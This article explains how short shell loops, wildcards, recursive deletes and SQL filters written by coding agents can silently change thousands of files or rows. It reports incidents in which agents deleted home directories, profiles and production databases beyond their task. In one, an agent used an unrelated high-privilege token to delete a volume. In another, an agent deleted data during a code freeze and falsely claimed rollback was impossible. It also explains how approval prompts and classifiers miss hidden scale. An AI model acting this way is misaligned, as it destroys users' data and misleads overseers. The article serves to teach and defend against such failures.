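# Hidden scale in loops, shell scripts and bulk queries written by coding agents

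## What a coding agent's tool call is, and how one call can affect thousands of things

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and edits in a loop, reading each result before the next step. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used examples. Each command or edit is a tool call. A single call can delete one file or every file in a directory, and can change one database record or all of them. The text of the call is often about the same length either way. This matters because people and programs commonly decide whether to allow a call by reading its text.

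Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude, its AI model, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods. A pod is the smallest unit that a user can create and manage in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and consists of one or more containers (packaged, isolated programs) with shared storage and networking (Kubernetes, *Pods*). Claude also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. A classifier, here a second model that checks calls before they run, flagged the destructive commands in time.

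Anthropic's account does not include the commands, so we can't tell from it how many calls the agent made. But the agent probably didn't write a separate request to stop processes on each of the two thousand pods. An agent would ordinarily use a short loop over a list, or one command with a filter that matches every pod, and either fits on one line.

### The loop, the harness and the shell

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex runs. A program takes the user's request, adds instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the program runs the call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single task can take hundreds of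 calls.

The program around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's glossary uses the word the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The model only produces text. Files and databases change when the harness runs that text, so the harness is the natural place to stop a bad call. Many harnesses therefore show the user an approval prompt, a dialog that displays the proposed call and lets the user allow or refuse it. A fixed rule can make the same decision, and so can a permission classifier, as in the pod case. All three are forms of per-call review, which means making one decision about each call before it runs.

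How much a reviewer learns from the call depends a good deal on the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents misuse filesystems, distinguishes built-in tools for common operations, such as reading or editing a file, from the shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands.

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a call to Claude Code's built-in edit tool contains a file path, a string to find and a replacement string. The edit fails unless the string to find matches exactly and occurs only once in the file, so an approver who reads the call can see the whole change. The exception is the `replace_all` option, which replaces every occurrence. The call then doesn't show how many replacements it will make, though they are all in the named file.

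The Codex shell tool takes a command and, optionally, a working directory and a time limit. None of these fields describes what the command will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a file edit specifies its changes in the call, while a shell command can invoke code that appears nowhere in its text. File edits can also be easier to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before each edit so the user can rewind. According to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation.

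Coding agents are given a shell as well as edit tools partly because built-in tools cover a fixed list of operations, so the agent needs the shell to run a test suite or a build. Using the shell can also cost less. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two sets of programming tasks, giving them either a full set of tools or little beyond the shell. With little beyond the shell, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, made 32% fewer calls on one task set and 24% fewer on the other. Its costs fell by 53% and 30% respectively, and it solved slightly more tasks. The researchers attribute this to capable models bundling several small operations into one command or script.

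The pattern does not hold for every model. The smallest one did much worse with the shell alone, and a model from Mistral lost 23 percentage points on one task set. Fan and colleagues also measured calls and lines of code, not the number of files or records each call touched, so their results are only indirect evidence about scale. Still, they suggest that a capable agent saves money by making fewer, larger calls, which are harder to read.

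### The affected set

Let *c* be the text of a tool call, and let *s* be the state of the system when the call runs: the files on disk, the rows (records) in each database table, the running processes, the working directory, and the account and connection in use. The affected set *A(c, s)* contains every object that *c* changes when it runs in *s*. The scale of the call is |*A(c, s)*|, the number of objects in that set.

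Some calls have a maximum scale that is clear from their text alone. The command `rm notes.txt draft.txt` removes at most two files, whatever else is on the disk. The command `rm *.txt` removes every file in the current directory whose name ends in `.txt`, which could be none or thirty thousand. Its scale is hidden, meaning that nobody can tell from the text how many files it will remove.

Even a skilled reviewer who sees only the call *c* cannot compute the affected set *A(c, s)*, because it also depends on the state *s*. Suppose the same call has an acceptable affected set in state *s₁* and a disastrous one in state *s₂*. The reviewer sees identical text in both cases, so any rule that decides from the text alone must give the same verdict in both, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

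Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a build command. In two workspaces, a user asks the agent to remove build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make` both times. `make` follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the instructions for `clean` delete only `build/`, which the next build recreates, but in the other they delete `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the repository's history.

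A command's effect can also depend on state other than files, such as which database a connection has selected. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) had agents built on small open-weight models carry out tasks containing hazards on nine database engines. One engine, Valkey, keeps its data in numbered databases. Its `FLUSHDB` command empties whichever database is selected, without naming it. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. On Valkey's default setup, 57 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data. In 23 of them, the agent meant to empty the staging area, which is used for testing, but emptied production instead. The researchers note that their choice of layout affected this figure.

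The agent that wrote the call usually has more information about *s* than the approver does, because it has read the output of earlier calls. But it has seen only what those calls printed, and the system may have changed since.

The number of things a call changes also depends on the unit. Dropping a table with eighty thousand rows changes one object if you count tables and eighty thousand if you count rows. For judging harm, it is generally more useful to count what somebody would have to restore, so rows rather than tables and files rather than directories.

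### Four places where scale hides

A short call can affect many things through repetition, containment, selection or indirection. The counts in the table are invented, and each could differ if the system were in a different state.

| Where the scale hides | Example call | Objects changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition: a loop runs one command many times | `for p in $(cat pods.txt); do kubectl delete pod "$p"; done` | 2,000 pods, if the list has 2,000 names |
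| Containment: one named object holds many others | `rm -r data/` | 40,000 files in that directory and below it |
| Selection: a filter picks out the objects | `UPDATE orders SET total_cents = total_cents * 1.1 WHERE country = 'TR'` | 12,000 rows that match |
| Indirection: the call runs code kept elsewhere | `make migrate` | 300 tables that the migration script alters |

These differ in how easily an approver can tell from the text that a call may affect many things. With a loop, the approver can at least see that the deletion will run more than once, and that the number of runs depends on the length of `pods.txt`, which the command doesn't show.

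Containment is easier to overlook because the call names a single thing. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped `~` refers to that directory in a shell. A storage volume can hold even more. Kaya and colleagues recount an April 2026 incident in which an agent deleted a volume that held a production database and its backups.

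With selection, the approver can read the condition but not how many objects meet it. Kaya and colleagues gave their agents one task to mark order 42 as shipped and another to raise the totals by 10% on orders from customers in Turkey. Each can be a single `UPDATE` statement in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. If order numbers are unique, the approver can tell from the first statement that it changes at most one row. The second would read the same whether the shop had three customers in Turkey or three hundred thousand. Commands outside databases can use similar filters, for instance to kill every process whose name matches a pattern.

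The approver has the least information when a command runs code that it doesn't show. Zhong and colleagues note that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. The approver can open the file, but the script may call a second script or a compiled program that people can't easily read, so reading the file doesn't always show everything the command will do.

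The four can also combine. If a loop visits *n* directories and deletes each one recursively, and directory *i* holds *mᵢ* files, the call deletes *m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ* files, and none of those numbers appears in its text. The queued deletions in the pod case may also have combined them, since one training job can occupy many GPUs.

### Scale and severity

A call that affects many things may do little harm. Deleting 50,000 cache files, for example, may only slow the next build, because the software regenerates them. But deleting a single file can make an entire archive unreadable if that file was the only copy of the encryption key.

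Anthropic graded the harm in flagged Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, and its description of the scale doesn't mention the number of objects affected. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The score depends on whether anyone can reverse the action and how far the damage spreads, which engineers often call the blast radius. Some of the worst actions change nothing. For example, an agent that reads a password file and prints its contents hasn't changed any files, but Zhong and colleagues observe that reading a secret can't be undone.

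The severity of a deletion also depends on whether the database engine can undo it. Kaya and colleagues counted only the losses that remained after they had tried each engine's own recovery methods. With the engines in their default configuration, no protected rows were permanently lost in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL and SQLite, protected rows were permanently lost in 15% of trials. These figures need caution, because in more than half of the loss trials across all engines the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table, and the researchers had purged the MySQL log that might have allowed a recovery.

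Anthropic used a separate scale to grade whether an action matched what the user asked for. A user who asks for a 10% increase on all Turkish orders wants a mass update, so a reviewer who blocks it because it touches 12,000 rows has made a mistake. The problem is out-of-scope actions, which affect objects the user did not authorize the agent to change. In 50 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. People are more likely to post alarming cases than dull ones, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

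A mistaken call that changes more objects is more severe mainly because it is more likely to change an important one. Kaya and colleagues built a test database in which they marked every fiftieth record in each production data set as protected, to represent data under a legal hold. If a mistaken delete removes *n* random rows from a large table marked this way, the chance that it removes at least one protected row is about 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one row, 64% for fifty and 98% for two hundred. Mistakes are seldom random in practice, and a delete that removes fifty consecutive records from that database will always include a protected one.

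## Loops, wildcards and recursive deletes in shell commands

A shell rewrites a command before running it. A user who approves an agent's shell command usually sees only the original line, so a short line can grow into a long list of deletions that nobody has read. Programs such as `rm` can delete even more than that list names, because they can work through whole directory trees.

The rules below apply to Bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems. A few details are different in Zsh, the default on Macs, and many are different in the Windows shells.

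### How one line becomes thousands of deletions

Suppose a company wants to delete old mail belonging to staff who have left, and an agent proposes this loop:

`for u in $(cat leavers.txt); do rm -r "$BASE/$u"/mail-*; done`

Bash works through it in this order:

1. It runs the nested command, `cat leavers.txt`, and splits the output into words at spaces and line breaks. If the file lists 30 people, the loop will make 30 passes.
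2. On each pass, it replaces `$BASE` and `$u` with their current values. This doesn't change the count as long as both variables hold what the agent expects.
3. It replaces `mail-*` with every name that matches. If each person has four such directories, `rm` receives four paths.
4. It runs `rm -r`, which deletes each directory and everything below it. Say that each holds 250 files.

The loop deletes 30 × 4 × 250 = 30,000 files. The first number is in a text file and the other two depend on what is on the disk, so none of them appears in the command.

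An agent that made 30 separate calls would read the result of each before making the next, and could stop after the first bad one. With a loop, it gets only one result, after the whole loop has finished. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so even that result doesn't show how many files it deleted.

Quotation marks decide which parts of a command Bash rewrites, and several of the accidents below come from getting them wrong.

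| Text in the command | Without quotes | In double quotes | In single quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `$x`, a variable | Its value, split at spaces into separate words | Its value, as one word | Unchanged |
| `$(...)`, a nested command | Its output, split the same way | Its output, as one word | Unchanged |
| `*`, a wildcard | Every matching name | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| `~` at the start of a word | The home directory | Unchanged | Unchanged |

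Small differences in spelling also change what a command deletes. `rm -r old*` deletes everything in the current directory whose name begins with "old". With a stray space, `rm -r old *` deletes anything named `old` and everything else in the directory except items whose names begin with a dot. A bare `*` skips those names, so `rm -rf project/*` leaves behind the hidden `.git` directory, which holds the version history, while `rm -rf project` deletes it.

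The current directory is part of the hidden state. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the agent means to empty `build`. But if `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails and `rm` still runs, emptying whatever directory the shell was already in. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` prevents this, because the shell then runs `rm` only if `cd` succeeds.

### Lists that come from another program

A loop can also take its list from a search. In `find . -name '*.tmp' -print0 | xargs -0 rm`, `find` searches the current directory and everything below it and prints the matching names. `xargs` adds those names to the end of `rm` commands, as many to each command as will fit, so twenty thousand names may need only a few `rm` runs.

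Without the `-print0` and `-0` options, `xargs` splits names at spaces, so it treats a file called `prod notes.tmp` as two names, `prod` and `notes.tmp`. If `xargs` passes these names to `rm -r` and a directory called `prod` exists, `rm -r` deletes it.

`xargs` also removes an accidental limit on scale. Linux limits the total length of a program's arguments, usually to about two megabytes. In a directory with enough matching files, `rm *.tmp` fails with "Argument list too long" and deletes nothing. An agent that gets this error will probably switch to `find` or `xargs`, which can handle any number of files.

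The list can come from a web service as well:

`curl -s "$API/jobs?state=idle" | jq -r '.[].id' | xargs -I{} curl -X DELETE "$API/jobs/{}"`

The first `curl` fetches a list of idle jobs, `jq` extracts their identifiers, and `xargs` sends one delete request for each. The number of deletions depends on what the server returns when the command runs. Many services return long lists a page at a time, perhaps 30 or 100 items, so an agent might see 30 jobs on one page and then run a loop that fetches every page and deletes thousands. Some services also ignore filters they don't recognize, so misspelling `state` could return every job, including the running ones. The scale of the deletion is no easier to detect on the server than it is for the approver, because each request deletes a single job.

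### One blank line

In the mail example, the agent knew roughly what the loop would do, and only the count was hidden. A small flaw in the list can also change which objects the loop deletes.

Suppose a file called `dirs.txt` lists 12 old experiment directories that hold 340 files between them. The agent writes:

`while read -r d; do rm -rf "$BASE/$d"; done < dirs.txt`

On each pass, `read` puts one line of the file into the variable `d`. If `BASE` is `/srv/experiments` and the first line is `run-01`, the first pass deletes `/srv/experiments/run-01`. After 12 passes the 340 files are gone, as the user wanted.

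If the file also contains a blank line, perhaps because a script joined two lists, `d` is empty on that pass and `"$BASE/$d"` becomes `/srv/experiments/`. `rm` then deletes the whole base directory, which holds 61,000 files.

The position of the blank line in the file makes no difference. The loop deletes everything at or below each of the 13 paths from `BASE/d₁` to `BASE/d₁₃`. For the blank line, the path is `BASE` itself, which contains all the others, so the loop deletes `BASE` and everything below it in any order.

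The text of the call is the same whether it deletes 340 files or 61,000. Opening `dirs.txt` would help, but a blank line is easy to miss, especially at the end of a file, where many editors show an empty line anyway.

The output wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The `-f` option suresses `rm`'s errors about missing files. If the blank line comes fifth, the remaining eight passes try to delete directories that no longer exist, print nothing, and report success.

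A blank line does no harm in a `for d in $(cat dirs.txt)` loop, because the shell splits the file into words and a blank line contains none. But this form also splits any name that contains a space, so guides to shell scripting generally recommend `while read`. An agent that follows this advice avoids the problem with spaces, but its loop also runs on blank lines, with the variable empty.

The common precaution `set -u` doesn't catch a blank line. It stops a script that uses an unset variable, but `read` has set `d` to an empty string. Replacing `$d` with `${d:?}` does catch it, because Bash then stops with an error if `d` is empty. A reviewer who sees `rm -rf "$BASE/${d:?}"` can tell from the command alone that a blank line won't cause a deletion, but a line that reads `../production` still could.

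### Empty and overwritten variables

If the base is empty instead of the name, the delete starts from the top of the filesystem. The best-known case long predates coding agents. In January 2015, bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* reported that Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing games, could delete every file a user owned, on all their drives.

CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* traces the bug to one line in Steam's script, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`. The variable should have held the path of Steam's directory. When it was empty, the line became `rm -rf "/"*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. The people affected seemed to have moved Steam's directories or started the script with its `--reset` option.

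One user quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* also lost the contents of the 3 TB external drive he used for backups, because Linux had attached the drive as a directory under `/media`. Valve said it had received "only a handful" of reports and had not yet reproduced the bug.

On most Linux systems, `rm` has a safeguard that stops it from deleting `/` itself, but the safeguard doesn't cover `/*`. The shell replaces `/*` with `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and the rest before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives a list of ordinary directories.

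An agent made much the same mistake in July 2026, according to *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, an account on the security blog The CyberSec Guru based on the user's own bug report. The user, Udaya Kumar P L, runs a project at The Mythic Society in Bengaluru that documents ancient inscriptions. He was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

The agent used `find` to look for cache directories and start a second shell for each one, with the script `"rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null"`. In the second shell, `$1` would have stood for the directory that `find` had found. But the agent had put the script in double quotes, so the first shell, where `$1` was empty, replaced it before the second one started. The second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which means the same as `rm -rf /*`. Single quotes around the script would have stopped the first shell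 from replacing `$1`.

The `2>/dev/null` at the end of the command made things worse because it discards error messages. A delete that starts at the root by mistake usually produces many of them when it reaches system files it doesn't have permission to delete.

WSL2 presents the Windows drives as directories under `/mnt`, so the delete continued onto drives C: and D:. The command ran under the web server's ordinary account, but WSL by default lets every Linux account write to those drives with the Windows user's permissions. That is a likelier explanation than elevated privileges, which The CyberSec Guru blames. The deletion ran for about four minutes. The agent noticed and tried to stop it, but a safety classifier blocked the attempt twice, and the deletion ended only when the user shut WSL down by hand.

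The society lost roughly 15% of its archive. Recovery software could list the file names but found only zeros in place of their contents, because the solid-state drive had already erased the space.

Nested shells also cause trouble on Windows, where each shell in a chain has its own quoting rules and can mangle a path. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that a cleanup step meant to delete a small temporary folder apparently deleted the whole workspace. The agent's tool had passed the command to PowerShell, which passed it to the older `cmd` shell, which ran `rmdir`. The user guesses that the path was lost during these steps, so `rmdir` fell back on the current directory. The main evidence, which is not conclusive, is that the command ran for about 14 seconds before timing out, far too long for a small folder. A post on Cursor's forum, *Serious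 data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, describes a similar loss, and a reply there calls the scenario familiar and links it to quoting.

A variable can also hold the wrong value because another part of the script uses the same name. Bash variables are shared across the whole script unless the author declares them local. If a function reuses `target` to store another path, a later `rm -rf "$target"` in the main script will delete that path.

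Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes an accident in August 2026 to a "variable collision" of this general kind. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) says he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. A script would delete each part once its agent had finished.

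When the user complained that the script was too complicated, the model started an unrequested review of its own design. The review set off a safety classifier twice, and each time Anthropic's software handed the work to an older model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" delete script that was meant to work only inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script would reject any other path, it ran the script on the user's home directory, and the script deleted the directory.

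Guillemot wrote only that the safeguard didn't work, so the claim of a variable collision relies on Tom's Hardware. The rest of the story relies on Guillemot's own account. Whatever the fault was, the test was badly designed because a failed safeguard would destroy real data. A throwaway directory outside `/tmp` would have tested the script just as well.

The only thing the script failed to delete was `/tmp`, which held the junk Guillemot had wanted to remove. Tom's Hardware puts the loss at 700 GB, including a week's work. Many of the files were also on GitHub, and Guillemot had Codex piece others together from fragments in Git data, session logs, `/tmp` and elsewhere.

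### The tilde

In December 2025 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` while cleaning up an old repository. The first three arguments are project directories, but the last, an unquoted tilde, is the user's home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later diagnosis that it had included the `~/` by accident.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* adds that the user lost documents, years of project files and the Mac's keychain, which stores passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service. Nothing could be recovered because the drive had erased the freed space. Docker makes sandboxes for agents and so has a reason to emphasize the danger, but the command itself is clear. The article offers several guesses about why the agent added `~/` but concedes that nobody knows.

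A tilde inside quotes doesn't expand to the home directory. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, warns in *SC2088* about lines such as `rm "~/Desktop/$filename"`, which look for a directory literally named `~`. Such a deletion usually fails harmlessly, but creating a directory with a quoted tilde is more dangerous. A script that runs `mkdir -p "~/backups"` makes a new directory called `~` inside the current one. If somebody later tries to remove it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`, the shell substitutes the home directory, and the command deletes that instead.

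An agent trying to delete a file named `~` can delete the home directory instead, as in the report that Zhong and colleagues collected. Docker describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had earlier created a directory with that name by mistake. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have removed it safely.

Approval prompts don't necessarily prevent these accidents, because the user approves the text before the shell expands it. Docker cites an October 2025 report by Mike Wolak, whose Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root directory even though he had not turned the prompts off. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages from system directories, and every user-owned file was gone.

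### Links and junctions

Links can cause a delete to remove files outside the path that `rm` received. In the examples so far, each delete stayed inside that path, even when the path was wrong.

A symbolic link is a small entry on disk that points to another file or directory. When `rm -r` finds one inside a directory tree, it deletes the link and leaves the target alone. But if `cache` is itself a link to a directory, the shell follows it to expand `cache/*` in `rm -r cache/*`, and `rm` deletes the real files in the target directory. Scripts that an agent writes from scratch may not protect link targets at all. Opus 4.8 had raised this danger during the review of Guillemot's script, and the "safe" delete was its solution.

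Windows has a similar feature called a junction, which makes one directory appear inside another. A junction looks like an ordinary directory to a program that doesn't check for one.

Junctions caused the largest of the file deletions reported in September 2026. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. A developer on Windows had asked Claude Code to update a mirror (a second copy) of a project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

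The old copy contained 614 junctions. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there, instead of deleting the junctions themselves. According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project, which would mean that 87% of the deletions were outside the directory the agent meant to clear. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

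The deletions also hit the `.git` directory. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the history of the project, which analyzed historical stock-options data, was unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

All of this comes from one person's account. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the original Reddit post as deleted. The split between mirror and live files is the developer's own analysis of the log. Still, the figures are consistent, and careless delete scripts on Windows fail in the same way no matter who writes them.

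An agent that counted the files first could still have made this mistake, because a counting tool that stops at junctions would have reported about 7,300 files and the script would then have deleted 55,550. A count is only useful if it follows the same links as the command that will run.

### One name for everything inside it

In some of these accidents, the shell runs the command exactly as the agent wrote it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from August 2026, describes an agent that a user had asked for a backup. The agent decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` to remove it. That was the user's profile directory, which holds their documents, settings and most of their other files.

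The agent seems to have been using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/` means `C:\Users\`. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the Windows spelling and mistook the other one for a temporary copy. The only source for the incident is a single Reddit post, and the explanation is partly guesswork. The user wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", which is more than the command would delete.

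This command contains a complete path, with no wildcards or variables. A reviewer who recognized the path could have stopped it, but the command would have looked the same if the agent had been right and `harih` had been a stray backup with a few files.

Docker reports a similar loss with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Nick Davidov asked it to organize his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The terminal commands bypassed the Mac's Trash, but he recovered the photographs from Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

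Terraform is a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, such as servers, databases and networks, from a written description. It records what it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. What it deletes therefore depends on the contents of a file that the command doesn't show, much as the experiment loop depended on the contents of `dirs.txt`.

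Kaya and colleagues describe a coding agent that was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club in February 2026 when it ran `terraform destroy` with a stale state file. The command deleted the production database, which ran on Amazon's RDS service, and its automated snapshots. Amazon normally deletes a database's automated snapshots with it but keeps manual ones. The data was recovered a day later because Amazon's support staff had an internal snapshot that the customer couldn't access.

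The April 2026 volume deletion happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent was working on a staging task when its credentials didn't match. According to Kaya and colleagues, an unrelated file contained a token with far more access than the task needed, and the agent found it and used it to delete a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The backups were on the same volume as the production database, so they offered no protection.

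The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports "significant data loss", but Kaya and colleagues found that Railway recovered the data from its own backups. Their account is safer to rely on, because the OECD marks its summary as AI-generated and the summary may describe the situation before the recovery.

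Kaya and colleagues point out that in both cases, and in an earlier one at the company SaaStr, the data survived because of a layer that the agent couldn't reach. At SaaStr, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database during a declared code freeze and then told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

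## SQL updates and deletes whose filter decides how many rows change

An SQL `UPDATE` or `DELETE` changes every row that meets the condition in its `WHERE` clause, or every row in the table if it has no `WHERE` clause. The PostgreSQL manual's *DELETE* page describes the result of an unfiltered delete as "a valid, but empty table". These statements usually don't list the rows they will change, whereas a shell builds a list of names before it runs `rm`, and an agent could print that list first.

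SQL marks a missing value with a null. Comparing a null with anything gives "unknown" instead of true or false, and an update or delete skips rows for which its filter is unknown. A delete with the filter `status <> 'paid'` therefore keeps the paid orders and any order with no status.

SQL has no standard way to specify roughly how many rows a delete should remove. MySQL's `DELETE` accepts a `LIMIT` clause that caps the number of rows, but PostgreSQL's does not, according to the copy of the PostgreSQL manual hosted by Crunchy Data.

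### One request and five deletes

Suppose a shop's `orders` table has 120,000 rows, and the user asks an agent to delete the 340 orders from the 85 customers who have closed their accounts. The `old_accounts` table lists the closed accounts, one per row, with the columns `account_id`, `region` and `closed_on`. Each `account_id` matches the customer's `customer_id` in `orders`.

The first statement below is right, and the other four contain mistakes.

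| Filter | Statement | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT account_id FROM old_accounts)` | 340 |
| Missing | `DELETE FROM orders` | 120,000 |
| Always true | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM old_accounts WHERE closed_on < '2026-01-01')` | 120,000 |
| Join too loose | `DELETE FROM orders USING old_accounts a WHERE orders.region = a.region` | 31,000 |
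| Column from the wrong table | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM old_accounts)` | 119,100 |

Few people or agents leave out the filter on purpose. It is more likely to go missing when a program builds the statement from parts and adds a `WHERE` clause only if it has conditions. A stray semicolon after `orders` also drops the filter if the client sends statements one at a time. The database runs the delete, then reports a syntax error in the leftover `WHERE`.

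The always-true filter tests only whether `old_accounts` contains any account that closed before 2026, though the date makes it look selective. Nothing in the subquery refers to the order, so the result is the same for all 120,000 rows. A simpler example is `status <> 'paid' OR status <> 'shipped'`, where the agent should have used `AND`. No order can have both statuses at once, so every order with a status passes at least one of the two tests.

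In the loose join, the agent matched orders to `old_accounts` by region when it should have matched them by account. PostgreSQL deletes every order whose region matches at least one row of that table. The 85 closed accounts are in three regions, so the query deletes all 31,000 of the shop's orders from those regions.

The last mistake is the hardest to see. The statement differs from the correct one by a single word, and it arguably reads better, since the same column name appears on both sides of `IN`. But `old_accounts` has no column called `customer_id`. This is what the database does with an order from customer 7001:

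1. It looks for `customer_id` in `old_accounts` and doesn't find it.
2. It looks in the table outside the subquery, `orders`, and finds a `customer_id` there. For this order, the value is 7001.
3. The subquery returns 7001 once for each of the 85 rows in `old_accounts`.
4. The filter tests whether 7001 is in a list of 85 copies of 7001. It is, so the database deletes the order.

The statement deletes all 119,100 orders that have a customer and leaves only the shop's 900 guest orders, because their `customer_id` is null. If `old_accounts` were empty, the subquery would return nothing and the statement would delete nothing. The statement therefore can't delete only the 340 orders.

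Microsoft's *Qualifying Column Names in Subqueries* warns that a query like this runs without error in SQL Server. Microsoft's *PRB*, an archived support note, calls the behavior correct and in line with the ANSI SQL standard, and advises writing the table name in front of each column. With `SELECT old_accounts.customer_id`, the database would have stopped with an error.

A user on TopAnswers, a site for technical questions, ran a delete that they expected to remove three rows, but it removed five. They had left the word `FROM` out of the subquery, so the database read the backup table's name as a label and, by the same rule, took the `id` column from the table they were deleting from. When they ran the subquery on its own, it failed with "Invalid column name".

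A delete whose filter lists what to keep, such as `WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT account_id FROM live_accounts)`, removes more rows as the list shrinks. If an earlier step failed and left `live_accounts` empty, the statement deletes all 120,000 orders. If the list contains even one null, it deletes none, because the `NOT IN` condition is then never true.

### When the change becomes permanent

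A database reports how many rows a statement changed, whereas `rm` doesn't report how many files it deleted. PostgreSQL would return `DELETE 119100` for the faulty subquery, and an agent that reads this output would be unlikely to miss the problem. By then it's usually too late to undo the deletion, because most database clients use autocommit by default, which makes each statement permanent as soon as it finishes.

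An agent can avoid changing too many rows by opening a transaction, a group of statements that the database can undo until they are committed. But many agents start a new client for every call, for instance with `psql -c "DELETE ..."`, and the transaction ends when the client closes. These agents have to put the delete and any check on the row count in the same call.

Rolling back doesn't always work either. In their study of agent mistakes in databases, Kaya and colleagues ran scripts that opened a transaction, destroyed data and then rolled back. The rollback restored deleted rows on all four engines they tested this way, but it restored a dropped table only on PostgreSQL and SQLite. MySQL and MariaDB commit the open transaction before they carry out a `DROP`, so the rollback didn't bring the table back.

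The row count also matters when it is zero. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write SQL for six changes to a university-style database, five times each. Each change could break a rule that the database didn't enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 answers included a check. When the prompt listed them, 40 of 60 added a condition to the write. If that condition fails, the statement changes no rows and reports no error, so an agent that ignores the count will treat the change as made. These were small writes with specified values, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models get a bulk filter wrong.

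### Rows in tables that the statement doesn't name

A foreign key is a rule that ties a row in one table to a row in another, such as each line of an order to the order itself. The database's designer chooses what happens when someone deletes an order that still has lines. The database can block the deletion, clear the lines' reference to the order, or delete the lines too, which is called a cascade.

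If each order in the shop has three lines and deletes cascade to them, deleting the right 340 orders also deletes 1,020 lines. With the faulty subquery, the statement deletes 119,100 orders and 357,300 lines. PostgreSQL would report only `DELETE 119100`, because it doesn't count rows deleted by the cascade.

Cascading deletes can remove many rows even when the filter matches only one. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 42` removes at most one row from `customers` if `customer_id` is unique. But if deletes cascade from customers to orders and from orders to order lines, it also removes all of that customer's orders and their lines. An approver can't tell whether this will happen without looking up the foreign keys.

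A trigger is code stored in the database that runs when rows in a particular table change. A trigger on `orders` might copy each deleted row to an archive or queue an email to the customer. A mistaken update to 120,000 orders could queue 120,000 emails, and restoring the table wouldn't unsend any that had already gone out. Triggers can also reduce the harm by checking a change and stopping it with an error.

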